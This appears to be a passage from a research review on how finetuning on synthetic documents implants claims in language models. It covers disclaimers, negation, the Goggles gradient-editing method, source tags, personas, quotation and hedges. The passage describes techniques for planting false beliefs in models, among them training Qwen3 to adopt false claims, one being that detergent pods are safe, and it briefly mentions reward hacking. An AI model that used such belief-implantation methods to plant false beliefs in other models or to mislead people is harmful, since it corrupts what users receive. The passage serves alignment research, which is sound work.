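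Another possibility is that training links the subject to the claim, here "cake" to "450", and loses the words that say how they are related. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, looked for this with invented facts such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton". One set of training texts stated each fact directly, in ten phrasings. The other set only implied it. A passage might give each of several cities a colour and then state that the capital of Andoria is coloured green. After finetuning, the researchers calculated a negation ratio:

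p("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

A model that has learned the fact should be much more likely to produce "Copperton" after "is" than after "is not". After training on the direct statements, the models were about equally likely to produce it after either. Training on the implied facts did not cause this problem. Llama 3 8B answered every simple question correctly after either kind of training, but on questions that required combining two facts, it scored 39% after the direct statements and 93% after the implied ones. The 70-billion-parameter version had similar results, so a larger model did not solve the problem.

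This explanation fits short, repetitive denials, because an association between two names cannot encode a "not". It also fits the finding that 40,000 paraphrases of a universe context taught models a claim they could repeat but not reason with. But Zhang and colleagues trained only on affirmative facts, so they did not test whether a model learns a denial as an assertion. Association alone also doesn't explain why reward hacking fell after Hu and colleagues trained models on documents that denied it. And an article with a disclaimer still asserts the claim outright, so a model could learn how the subject and the claim are related and still believe the claim.

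It may matter more that finetuning includes no step in which the model draws a conclusion. The model computes a probability for each token of the document, and its weights change. A human reader might think "so none of this is true" after reading the disclaimer, but that sentence isn't in the text, so the model isn't trained on it. That would explain how Slocum and colleagues' models could identify the documents as false when asked and still learn from them.

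Experiments on ordinary inferences support this idea. Lampinen and Chaudhry found that models did worse after finetuning on information than when they read it in a prompt. They narrowed this gap by having a model write out inferences with the training data in its context, then adding those inferences to the data. In some cases finetuning then did better than the prompt. Park and colleagues found a similar gap with their news items. Models of 3 billion parameters or more answered well with the news in the prompt but poorly after finetuning on the news alone. Training on questions and answers that the models had written themselves brought the larger ones close to their prompted performance in mathematics and coding. Neither study included qualifiers, but if the result carries over, a model would keep a qualifier when its training data state the conclusion a reader should draw, such as "this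 dentist does not exist".

### Representations of truth that ignore negation

Another possible explanation is that a model's internal representation of truth depends only on whether the things in a sentence belong together, so a "not" makes no difference to it. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock tested this with true and false statements about geography, training probes on simple statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and applying them to negated ones, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The score, d′, is zero if a probe cannot separate true statements from false ones, and negative if it tends to mistake one for the other. The highest possible score was 4.54.

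In the base models of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probe scored −1.28 and −1.43 on the negated statements. It tended to class "The city of Bokaro is not in China" as false, apparently because Bokaro and China do not belong together. The models still contained information about the negation, since probes trained on negated statements separated them perfectly in all the base models. But OLMo 2 and Apertus made little or no use of it when asked whether the negated statements were true, scoring 0.80 and −0.88. Supervised finetuning on example conversations raised those scores to 3.36 and 4.54. The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 did not need this correction.

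The problem can also vary by layer within one network. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on affirmative statements reversed true and false for negated ones in layers 4 to 10 but did well in the middle layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that success on negation depends more on the model than on the type of probe, which would fit the differences Laubrock found.

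This explanation might apply to some models but not to Qwen3-8B, which Penman trained. Laubrock's tests also concern statements in a prompt, and a model that reads a denial correctly there may still fail to learn it from training.

Models are worse at answering a negated question than at judging a negated statement. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer ("Madrid") to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in about 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. Models were more likely to repeat an answer when they had been confident in it.

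The researchers then examined four open models and found that the "not" weakened the parts of the network that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthened parts that favour other cities. The models failed when this suppression was too weak to overcome a strongly supported answer. Yoon and colleagues did not study what models learn from denials, but the mechanism suggests a difficulty. A "not" can suppress a stored answer when it appears in the prompt. If training on a denial has strengthened the link between cakes and 450°F, a later question about cakes would contain no "not" to suppress that link.

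The missing conclusion is the best supported of these explanations, partly because researchers have tested one of its predictions. If models drop qualifiers because training never rewards the right conclusion, training them on answers that state that conclusion should prevent this.

### In-context distillation

In-context distillation trains a model to answer as it would with a text in its prompt, even when the text is absent. The teacher and the student are copies of the same model, but only the teacher has the text in its prompt. Training adjusts the student's weights until its token probabilities match the teacher's. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) traces the method to work published in 2021 and 2022. Unlike some later versions, those early ones did not aim to store a document's knowledge in the model.

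Penman used it to add a qualifier. The training documents asserted their claims with no disclaimer, but the teacher's prompt stated that the content was fictional. The student learned from both at once, with the loss

L = L(documents) + β · KL(teacher's answers),

where L(documents) is the ordinary next-token loss and the KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's on a set of questions about the claims. The weight β sets the balance between them, and values of 0.5, 1 and 2 gave similar results.

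How well the student learns depends partly on who writes the answers. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes them and the student learns to match them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and training corrects them using the teacher's probabilities. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares the two for teaching models the content of documents, and finds on-policy distillation consistently weaker on two sets of questions. It was least efficient on documents with the most information that the student could not have guessed. A student that hasn't learned that the dentist is invented will rarely write that he is, so the teacher has few such answers to reinforce. Penman used answers written by the teacher.

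With this added signal, the model treated Ed Sheeran's Olympic win as false in 95% of its answers and the dentist as invented in 100%. With disclaimers in the text but no added signal, the rates were 22% and 0%. An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore store a qualifier together with the content it applies to, but ordinary training on text containing the qualifier does not make it do so.

The drawback is that each new set of documents needs its own questions and teacher answers. Penman did not run the method on the 24 novelists and 50 other invented entities because it would have taken about a thousand more questions.

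### How Goggles edits the gradient

Goggles is Penman's attempt to do this preparation once and reuse it. It is a set of small neural networks that alter the gradient while another model is being finetuned. The documents contain no disclaimer and the loss is the usual one, so the qualifier enters only through the altered gradient.

Each LoRA module, meaning one pair of the matrices A and B, has its own network. For every token in a document, the network receives three inputs:

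- the activations entering the LoRA module, which reflect the content of the document
- the gradient at the module's output, which indicates how ordinary training would change it
- the module's current output, which reflects what it has learned so far

From these it computes a correction, r, averaged over the document's tokens. The update to the LoRA weights φ is then

φ(new) = Adam(φ(old), g + r),

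where g is the ordinary gradient and Adam is a standard rule for turning gradients into weight changes. Goggles is active only during training. Afterwards the result is an ordinary LoRA that works without it.

To teach the small networks which corrections to make, Penman first trained them on about 40,000 documents covering some 4,000 invented subjects, and on disclaimer-free versions of four of the larger document sets from Mayne and colleagues. The procedure has four steps.

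1. The original Qwen3-8B acts as the teacher. Its prompt contains the document, a statement that the content is fictional and the corresponding real fact. It answers questions about the subject as if from memory. Asked about an invented material called Crysolene-7, for example, it gives the reported strength but adds that neither the material nor its discoverer is real.
2. In the inner loop, a LoRA trains on the documents for 20 steps, with Goggles correcting each gradient.
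3. The model with this LoRA is given the same questions without the document or the statement, and its token probabilities are compared with the teacher's.
4. In the outer loop, training adjusts Goggles itself so that its corrections bring the answers closer to the teacher's.

Tracing how each correction affected the final answers over a whole run would take too much memory, so Penman replayed two stretches of three steps from each group of 20 and traced the effects through those. The inner runs were at most 20 steps at first, and the limit rose gradually to 300.

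Step 3 uses the reverse KL divergence, which for one token position is

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ p_S(v) · log( p_S(v) / p_T(v) ),

summed over every possible token v, where p_S and p_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities. It heavily penalises a student for giving probability to tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. Suppose the teacher gives "fictional" 99% and "real" 1%, while the student gives each 50%. The reverse KL is about 1.6. The forward KL, which swaps the two models, is about 0.6. Penman chose the reverse version to push the student towards the teacher's answer and away from a mixture of both. A second term with equal weight covers unrelated trivia and general questions, on which the student should answer as the original model does.

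### Results and limits of Goggles

Penman tested the finished Goggles on documents it had not been trained on. The table gives the share of answers that treated the content as false.

| Method | Sheeran's Olympic win | Invented dentist | 24 invented novelists | 50 invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goggles, fictional frame | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 0.76 ± 0.01 | 0.89 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.03 |
| Goggles, provenance frame | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 0.93 ± 0.04 | 0.98 ± 0.02 |
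| In-context distillation | 0.95 | 1.00 | not run | not run |

These figures come from the paper's main results table. The appendices give different values for some runs, including 0.90 for both Goggles with the fictional frame and in-context distillation on the Sheeran claim. The differences are small compared with the gap between these methods and disclaimers.

For the provenance frame, Penman trained a separate Goggles with a teacher whose prompt stated that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had planted the document in the training data to test whether models absorb false claims. Models trained through this version named the source in 79% of the answers that rejected the dentist claim and 10% of those that rejected Sheeran's win, where the questions were more varied. They never named it in reply to neutral questions. So the models had learned both where the content came from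 and that it was false, and could answer with or without mentioning the source.

The models did not call everything fictional, though that would have been one way to score well here. Scores on two general tests, TruthfulQA and GPQA, stayed within measurement noise. Penman also tested real facts connected with the invented subjects, and the answers changed barely more than after ordinary finetuning. The provenance frame affected these answers slightly more than the fictional frame did.

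Penman reports that the frame persists under continued finetuning that pushes the model towards the claim. In the Sheeran and dentist runs, the share of answers rejecting the content rose early and stayed high until the runs ended at 656 steps, more than twice the length of the longest run used to train Goggles. But Goggles was on for the planted documents throughout, and only the ordinary texts mixed in with them bypassed it, so these runs do not test whether the qualifier would survive if someone later trained the finished model on the same documents without Goggles.

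In ablations, Penman removed or changed one part of the method at a time and found that most parts were necessary. Training became unstable and failed without separate inputs for each token, without the LoRA module's current output, or with purely linear networks. When the inner runs never grew beyond 20 steps, the result worked moderately well on short runs but damaged the model on long ones. Rejection of the Sheeran claim fell to 0.32, and the GPQA score fell from 0.46 to 0.04. Restricting each correction to a single learned direction barely affected the Sheeran and dentist results but cut the score on the novelists to 0.26. Replacing reverse KL with forward KL gave similar results but made training less stable.

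Goggles also changes the weights much more than ordinary finetuning does. The largest singular value of the LoRA update, a measure of how much it can amplify a signal, averaged 43 with Goggles and 3.5 without. Capping it at 3.35 didn't noticeably hurt the scores, and Penman recommends using a cap by default.

Training one Goggles takes about 12 hours on 16 H100 GPUs, and it works only for one frame, one base model and one LoRA configuration. All the experiments used Qwen3-8B, and nobody knows whether the method works on larger models or when training all of a model's weights. A Goggles also fails to apply its frame if the learning rate is lower than the one used to train it. The ± figures come from a single trained Goggles, so they do not show how much the results would vary if Penman trained it again.

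Goggles also does not detect which documents are false. It gives the same status to every document that passes through it, so someone has to sort the documents first. A text that mixes true and false statements, or that presents a claim as merely likely, would need a different frame. Penman tested only frames that treat the content as invented.

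## Sources, speakers and quotation

Penman's provenance frame taught a model where a claim came from by altering the gradient. Writers usually identify the source in the text, with an attribution such as "Marta says" or "according to a baking manual". A model trained on attributed claims can fail to retain the source, or it can retain the source and still state the claim as fact. Finetuning can also teach a model to learn more from one source than from another, but in the experiments that show this, the training data first established a track record for the source's label.

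### Tags with a track record

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) finetuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on statements from two invented sources. The paper gave each of 4,000 famous people a random string as an alias. A "definition" links an alias to a person, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag that stands for the source. The tags are random strings too, so the model has no reason to prefer one before training.

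The training had two stages:

1. The first stage mixed definitions with questions and answers about the aliases, all as separate documents. If a definition had the reliable tag, the answers fitted the person it named, so the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". If it had the unreliable tag, the answers never fitted. An alias defined as Socrates might have lived in the UK, for example.
2. The second stage contained only definitions, for new aliases, with one tag or the other. It had no questions, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the tags differently.

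The researchers then asked about the new aliases, for example when each person was born and what they did, and averaged the results over 20 runs. The model answered more accurately when the definition had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as "small but significant" and call the effect implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text. The next-token loss was practically the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to write both equally well but used the reliably tagged ones more when answering questions.

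The gap was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. On that test, however, definitions with a tag new to the model did better than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why. The experiment shows a difference between a good record and a bad one, but not that a good record makes a source more persuasive than an unknown one.

The unreliable tag did not prevent learning either. In the first stage, the model did slightly worse on aliases with unreliable definitions than on aliases with no definition. It had learned some of the false definitions even though its training questions contradicted them.

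Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how well the tags predicted the truth. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags and learned the definitions that agreed with the questions. The tags mattered more as they became more reliable. At 95% reliability, the model learned false definitions with the usually reliable tag better than true ones with the usually unreliable tag.

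The effect also depended on word order and was clear only when the person's name came last. When the tag came last, the effect was weaker on the ordinary questions and absent when the researchers asked for the name. The effect first became noticeable in Pythia models with 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones.

An experiment in *Taken out of context* (2023) produced a much larger effect by using two sources that disagreed. The researchers finetuned GPT-3 on data in which "TechNews" and "BusinessNews" gave conflicting descriptions of each of 60 fictional chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included an unsourced description that matched one of the two. The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did.

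| How often TechNews was right | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model had learned which source to follow for chatbots it had seen no independent description of, but it only had to recall a description. When the researchers asked models to act as the chatbot that the better source described, early results were inconclusive.

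### Why a tag can change what a model learns

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two main explanations. The first concerns gradients, the directions in which training moves the weights. If g_D is the gradient for a definition and g_Q the gradient for a question about the same alias, one small training step of size η on the definition changes the loss on the question by about

−η · (g_D · g_Q).

When the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and learning the definition also improves the answer. When they are unrelated, the model can learn to write the definition without answering any better. In the first stage, aligning these gradients helps when definitions are reliable and hurts when they are unreliable.

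The researchers checked this on models that had finished only the first stage. For aliases the models had not yet trained on, the gradients of definitions and questions were more similar under the reliable tag. Some theory suggests that training on small batches favours aligned gradients, and the effect weakened as batches grew. But performance on everything else fell too, so this is weak evidence about the cause.

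The second explanation is that the model stores definitions from the two sources differently and learns to retrieve only the reliable ones. To test this, the researchers trained probes on the model's activations as it read a question, to predict which tag had appeared with the alias. The probes failed when the tag came first in the definition, so the model probably doesn't look up a claim's source when it answers. If this holds for ordinary documents, a model could rely less on a source's claims and still be unable to identify the source.

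A third reading is that the model learns the tags as words for "is" and "is not". The researchers tried using these words as tags without the first stage, relying on what Pythia had already learned about them. The model learned the "is" statements better when asked for the name behind an alias, but not when asked about attributes such as the country where the person lived. The word "not" therefore had a limited effect on what the model learned, whereas the random tags affected answers to both kinds of question after the first stage.

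### Credible names in synthetic documents

Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect in SDF. They had Claude revise their finished documents in four ways, changing as little else as possible. The first revision replaced the invented people and institutions with well-known, credible ones. The second used believable invented ones, which is different from labelling a document as fiction. The third removed all affiliations and other marks of credibility, and the fourth replaced technical language with everyday wording.

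The names and institutions made no clear difference to belief. Everyday wording lowered belief somewhat on some tests, particularly the one in which the model compares descriptions of the true and false worlds. That result is hard to interpret. Those descriptions are highly technical, so they may have been less familiar to a model trained on plain language. Rewriting the documents also changed more of the text than swapping names did, and it often made them more generic.

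Style could still be a cue to reliability. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy in language models, points out that pretraining mixes documents from many sources without labelling them. A model that learns to tell sources apart must therefore rely mainly on superficial features of style. Technical vocabulary might be one such feature, but Slocum and colleagues did not separate its effect from those of other features.

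Their test also had no untrustworthy source, such as a tabloid or a notorious hoaxer. It compared credible names only with invented names and with no name. The result suggests that adding a respected name does little to strengthen an implanted belief, but it doesn't show whether a disreputable name would weaken one.

### When a source label matters

The two sets of results are consistent if a label affects learning only after training has made it predictive. Krasheninnikov's tags indicated which definitions would help the model answer questions, while the names in the SDF documents predicted nothing, since every document supported the same claim. The 50% conditions support this account, because when neither source was more reliable, the tags did not affect Pythia and GPT-3 showed little preference for TechNews.

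Sutradhar and Roger's fact tag is another example. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced while the model answered. In the original Qwen3-8B, a false fact in the tag raised this measure well above its usual level. After the model trained on thousands of documents that agreed with their tags, the measure was near zero for false facts in the tag. When the same statements were in the system prompt without the tag, the measure was also lower than in the original model, but not as low as with the tag.

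The trained models were less likely to adopt facts about events after their knowledge cutoff. They kept naming the prompt as the source, which Sutradhar and Roger attribute to the models' lack of prior knowledge of the events. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that used the fact without naming the tag or the prompt. This also reduced citations in answers to other kinds of question, so developers can deliberately train a model to drop an attribution.

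Labels also gain some predictive value during pretraining. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that junk text in the training mix reduced how much useful knowledge a model stored, and that adding a special token to the useful documents, much like a domain name, limited this loss. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address before its text, then left the addresses out for the last 10% of training. The models learned more efficiently, and an address in the prompt could later steer their output.

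Replacing invented institutions with real ones in SDF did not help Slocum and colleagues, although real names should have some influence because models have encountered them before. A history of reliability is apparently not enough by itself, even though *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that 13 language models ranked sources in a highly consistent order of credibility when passages in the prompt contradicted each other.

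Repetition may explain this. In *Whose Facts Win?*, repeating information from a less credible source could reverse the models' preference, and SDF repeats a claim across thousands of documents. The SDF documents also had no rival source, unlike TechNews and BusinessNews. A direct test would first train a model on data in which one named source is usually right and another usually wrong, then implant the same claim from each. No published experiment appears to have done this.

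### Speakers as personas

A model may also learn a claim as something a particular kind of speaker would say. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposed that models group the writers of their training text into personas by shared features, such as a formal style. Truthful writers tend to resemble each other, so the model can infer from the context whether the writer is likely to be truthful and continue accordingly.

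Some of their evidence comes from Alpaca, an early chat model. Probes could predict somewhat better than chance whether the model would answer a question truthfully, using only its activations on the question. The researchers then finetuned it on true answers to questions about common misconceptions. Truthful answers to unrelated questions from the same benchmark rose from 39% to 74%, while finetuning on false answers lowered them to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia did not help. On a second set of misconceptions, finetuning on true answers raised truthfulness only slightly, from 54% to 59%, although false answers still reduced it. The gain may partly reflect patterns in the benchmark, where "no" is often the right answer.

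Joshi and colleagues tested the idea more cleanly with invented arithmetic. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, so the same expression could equal 5 if the operator meant addition or 1 if it meant subtraction. Each equation began with the name of an "agent", and some agents used the true meaning more often than others. The researchers trained a small model from scratch and tested it on agents whose use of one operator it had never seen.

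When the training data contained a group of agents that were truthful about everything, the model predicted that a new truthful agent would also be truthful about the unseen operator. In another version, each main agent was truthful about only two of the four operators. The model then predicted that the most truthful new agent would get the unseen operator wrong, because the agent it most resembled had got it wrong. A speaker's record of accuracy carried over to a new subject only when the speaker belonged to a recognisable type.

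Probes of the model also recovered the true answer in at least 92% of cases and the false one in at least 79%, whichever agent was speaking, but did much worse on an unrelated control answer. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model computes both answers and outputs the one that fits the speaker. The agents had explicit name tokens, which real text often lacks. But if larger models work in a similar way, training on "Marta believes X" could leave the true answer intact and add X as the answer the model gives when writing as Marta.

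### Documents about what Qwen3 believes

In a similar 2026 experiment, researchers finetuned Qwen3-32B on documents with the message "Qwen3 believes X, even though X is false". They wanted to know whether the model predicts what a character called Qwen3 would say, including its mistakes, or answers using everything it knows.

In the main example, X was the false claim that the enzyme pyruvate dehydrogenase does not need lipoic acid to work. The researchers wrote about 20,000 documents of around 1,000 tokens each and mixed in two ordinary web texts for every synthetic one. Otherwise they largely followed the standard SDF recipe. None of the documents showed Qwen3 making the mistake in a conversation.

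They then tested the model under five conditions:

- a short system prompt that identified it as Qwen3
- a long system prompt in the style of a commercial assistant, also identifying it as Qwen
- a short system prompt that identified it as Claude
- an instruction to role-play Qwen3 as well as possible
- no system prompt

Eight of the 16 test questions were about the attribution, such as which AI model gets this enzyme wrong, and the other eight were about the enzyme itself. The model answered each question four times, and another language model scored the answers from 1 to 10.

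The model learned the attribution under all five conditions, but it adopted the false claim itself more often when told that it was Qwen, and most often when asked to role-play Qwen. In one answer as Qwen, it denied that the enzyme needs lipoic acid and invented a chemical mechanism to explain why. As Claude, it gave the correct account. The researchers chose these two answers because they showed the strongest contrast.

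They repeated the experiment with other claims, and the results varied.

| Claim attributed to Qwen | Harmful to a user? | Did the model adopt it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pyruvate dehydrogenase does not need lipoic acid. | No | Yes, mainly as Qwen |
| Carbonic anhydrase, another enzyme, uses magnesium instead of zinc. | No | Yes, mainly as Qwen |
| A misconception about carnitine | No | Yes, mainly as Qwen |
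| The Great Wall of China is visible from space. | No | Yes, but equally as Claude |
| A misconception about haemoglobin | No | Little |
| Nickel carbonyl, a toxic compound, forms only in industrial conditions. | Yes | Less than the harmless claims |
| False claims about diethyl ether and hydrofluoric acid | Yes | Little |
| Eating a laundry detergent pod is safe. | Yes | Very little, except in role-play |

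The Great Wall claim is a famous misconception that was certainly in the model's training data, which may be why the name in the prompt made no difference. The haemoglobin result has no obvious explanation. For the harmful claims, the researchers suggest that the safety-minded character the model plays as an assistant may have offset its tendency to predict Qwen3's mistakes. Those claims may also have been less plausible, and the detergent claim contradicts widely reported warnings.

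As a control, the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training on them. The model again learned that Qwen holds the false belief, but it did not adopt the belief under any system prompt. The comparison is imperfect because the prompt held at most 30,000 tokens, against about 20 million in training, and because the conversation was odd, with a user pasting in many documents and then asking a question closely related to them.

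Reasoning also slowed the effect. When told it was Qwen, the model adopted a false claim within 500 training steps without reasoning, but took more than 3,000 steps to reach the same score with reasoning. In a related test, the researchers taught the model some true events from 2025, along with the fact that Qwen's training data ended in October 2024. The model declined to answer questions about those events 5% or 6% of the time when told it was Qwen, 17% in the role-play and at most 2% otherwise.

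The attribution largely survived in this experiment. Outside the Qwen prompts, the model could usually say that Qwen believed X without stating X as fact. But every document also included a denial of X, which may explain much of this result. The model also had accurate information about most of the claims before training. The experiment does not show whether an attribution survives without a denial, or when the model has no prior knowledge about the claim.

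The Qwen3 experiment measured only answers, so it doesn't show whether the model that was told it was Qwen came to believe X or treated the system prompt as an instruction to play a part. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play characters with outdated beliefs, such as Aristotle. Prompts, examples and supervised finetuning changed what the models said but barely changed what truth probes detected inside them. Some other kinds of character training did change what the probes detected.

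### Quotation, reported speech and factive verbs

The Qwen3 documents used a belief report, one of several ways to write down someone else's claim. These forms commit the writer to different things.

| Form | Example | What the writer commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Direct quotation | Marta said, "Cakes need 450°F." | Marta used these words. |
| Reported speech | Marta said that cakes need 450°F. | Marta said something with this meaning. |
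| "According to" | According to Marta, cakes need 450°F. | Marta is the source of the claim. |
| Belief report | Marta thinks that cakes need 450°F. | Marta holds this view. |
| Factive verb | Marta realises that cakes need 450°F. | Cakes need 450°F, and Marta has grasped it. |

According to *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023), non-factive verbs such as "think", "believe" and "claim" entail neither the truth nor the falsity of what follows. However, *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) reports that some linguists hold that "John thinks A" weakly implies that A is false, since a speaker who accepted A could have said "knows". The study found that both people and language models leaned towards assuming that the belief was mistaken when a story used "thinks".

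A factive verb presents the claim that follows it as true. *FactKG* (2023), a fact-checking dataset, uses "realize" and "remember" to build sentences with this assumption, called a presupposition. The presupposition survives negation, so "Marta doesn't realize that cakes need 450°F" still implies that cakes need 450°F. A writer who wants to reject the claim should therefore avoid the verb. "Know" is usually factive too, but *Belief in the Machine* (2024) lists everyday exceptions, such as "I knew Hillary Clinton would win the election".

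The forms also differ in what a model learns to predict. A direct quotation contains the claim word for word, so training on it teaches the model to predict the same tokens as a plain assertion would. An attribution at the start of the sentence is at least in context when the model predicts the claim. In "Cakes need 450°F, according to Marta", the model predicts the whole claim before it reaches the source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found weaker results when the tag came last, which is consistent with this, although their tags were random strings.

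### Attributed claims in a prompt

Models do respond to these differences when they read a sentence in a prompt. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, wrote 3,462 false statements in 19 ways each, such as "According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London" and "My brother believes the capital of France is London". They gave them to models from three families and asked whether Paris was the capital and whether London was. Their score is

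context-following rate = C / (C + M),

where C counts the cases in which both answers followed the prompt and M those in which both followed the model's memory. They left out facts that a model did not know to begin with.

Across 16 models, appeals to an authority ranked significantly higher than chance and belief reports ranked significantly lower. Hearsay ("I've heard that...") did not differ significantly from chance. The authority sentences named reputable sources, so the result doesn't show that "according to" is persuasive when the source is not well regarded. In the Llama and Gemma families, larger models tended to follow false statements less.

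Models can confuse whether someone believes a claim with whether the claim is true. The study *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) gave ten models sentences such as "I believe that X" and asked "Do I believe that X?". The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. The study used 18 wordings, including "was told" and "read online". Depending on the wording, models did up to 50 percentage points better when X was true, or up to 14 points better when it was false.

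### Missing training experiments

No published experiment appears to have finetuned a model on the same claims written as direct quotations, reported speech and plain assertions, then tested what it believes. Factive verbs also appear to be untested. They might work like plain assertions, since the writer commits to the claim, but this prediction is based only on grammar.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues provide a partial test of "according to". They report that their effect also appears when a source tag precedes definitions of the form "According to many texts, xyz refers to Cleopatra", so the phrase did not prevent the model from learning the definitions or distinguishing the tags. However, they did not compare this wording with a plain definition, and "many texts" is closer to an endorsement than to one speaker's opinion. For belief reports, the nearest evidence is the Qwen3 experiment,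 which added denials and used an unusual believer.

*Mind the Quote* (2025), the closest training work on quotation, trained added modules so that chat models could use passages quoted from earlier in a conversation. The trained versions consistently did better than untrained ones, and on questions that depended on the exact position of the quoted text, they scored 90% with a Qwen model and 95% with a Llama model. The tests measured whether a model could find and use a quotation in the conversation, not whether it would repeat the quotation's content as fact after being trained on it.

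## Hedges and degrees of confidence

A hedge such as "may" or "probably" can get lost at three points. The model that writes or revises a training document can strengthen the wording, the model trained on that document can learn the claim without the hedge, and the trained model can leave the hedge out when it answers. Researchers have measured the losses in rewriting and have trained models to hedge their answers, but almost no one has studied the step in between, training on hedged claims.

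### Hedges lost in writing and revision

Language models write the documents for SDF, so a hedge in the universe context has to survive at least one draft and one revision before training begins. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often rewriting by a model changes the certainty of a text, which they call certainty distortion. They used 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from radiology reports, half of which were chosen for their uncertain wording. Five models paraphrased each sentence, rewrote the scientific findings for *The New York Times*, and simplified the radiology sentences for patients.

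GPT-5.4 mini then compared each rewrite with its original, without labels, and rated which sounded more certain on a five-point scale. It rated each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted contradictory ratings as ties. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that sounded more or less certain than the original.

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
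|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Many of these changes were slight. The rate for news rewriting falls to between 4% and 16% if it includes only pairs in which one text was rated "clearly more certain" than the other. People also find certainty hard to judge. When 129 people rated 240 of the pairs, their agreement was only about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 mini's ratings correlated better with the average human rating (0.47) than a typical person's did (0.34).

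Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 8B strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them. GPT-5.4 nano strengthened and weakened scientific claims about equally often, but strengthened radiology sentences three times as often as it weakened them. Llama 3.3 70B was also balanced on scientific claims but mostly weakened the radiology sentences. The models were most likely to strengthen heavily hedged text. All except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened between 50% and 75% of the least certain scientific findings.

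Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". With the scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase.

Attributions changed too, although Belem and colleagues give examples but no count. In one original, three in four participants "perceived" advertisements to breach a code. In Claude's paraphrase, they "identified" the advertisements as violating it, which presents the violation as real. Another paraphrase dropped "It was concluded that" and stated the conclusion as a finding. In the news versions, "These studies provide evidence that" became "Scientists have discovered that".

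Shortening explains part of the effect, because a model that cuts words may cut the hedge. But the changes persisted in rewrites that differed from the original by at most one word. The models' assessments of the claims did not predict which ones they would strengthen. Genre may contribute, since science journalism often drops hedges, but human-written news versions of the same findings changed the certainty in only 24% of cases. The comparison is rough because the human writers had different instructions and more context.

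Larger models still changed the certainty of many findings they rewrote as news: 56% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 46% for GPT-5.4. Telling models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the degree of certainty lowered the average rate of these changes from 51% to 40% for paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for news. With the instruction about certainty, models weakened claims about as often as they strengthened them.

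SDF documents are much longer than one sentence. In a test on 500 complete abstracts, the models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of claims, strengthening them 3 to 11 times as often as weakening them. Belem and colleagues have not checked this version of their measure against human ratings.

Nobody seems to have measured certainty distortion in an SDF pipeline, but a rough calculation shows why it could matter. Suppose a model writes 40,000 documents from a hedged universe context and clearly changes the certainty in 10% of them, strengthening the claim in 60% of those and weakening it in the rest. About 2,400 documents would state the claim more firmly than intended. In the standard recipe, that many documents can be enough to make a model believe an asserted claim. The other documents would hedge the claim about as much as intended, or more, and their effect on the model is unknown.

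The usual revision step could remove more hedges. Slocum and colleagues found that their revised documents were more effective because they supported the claim directly, but they did not test hedges. A model told to make a document more direct may well remove a phrase like "early results suggest". If the trained model then states the claim without the hedge, the cause may be the documents rather than the training.

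### Training on hedged claims

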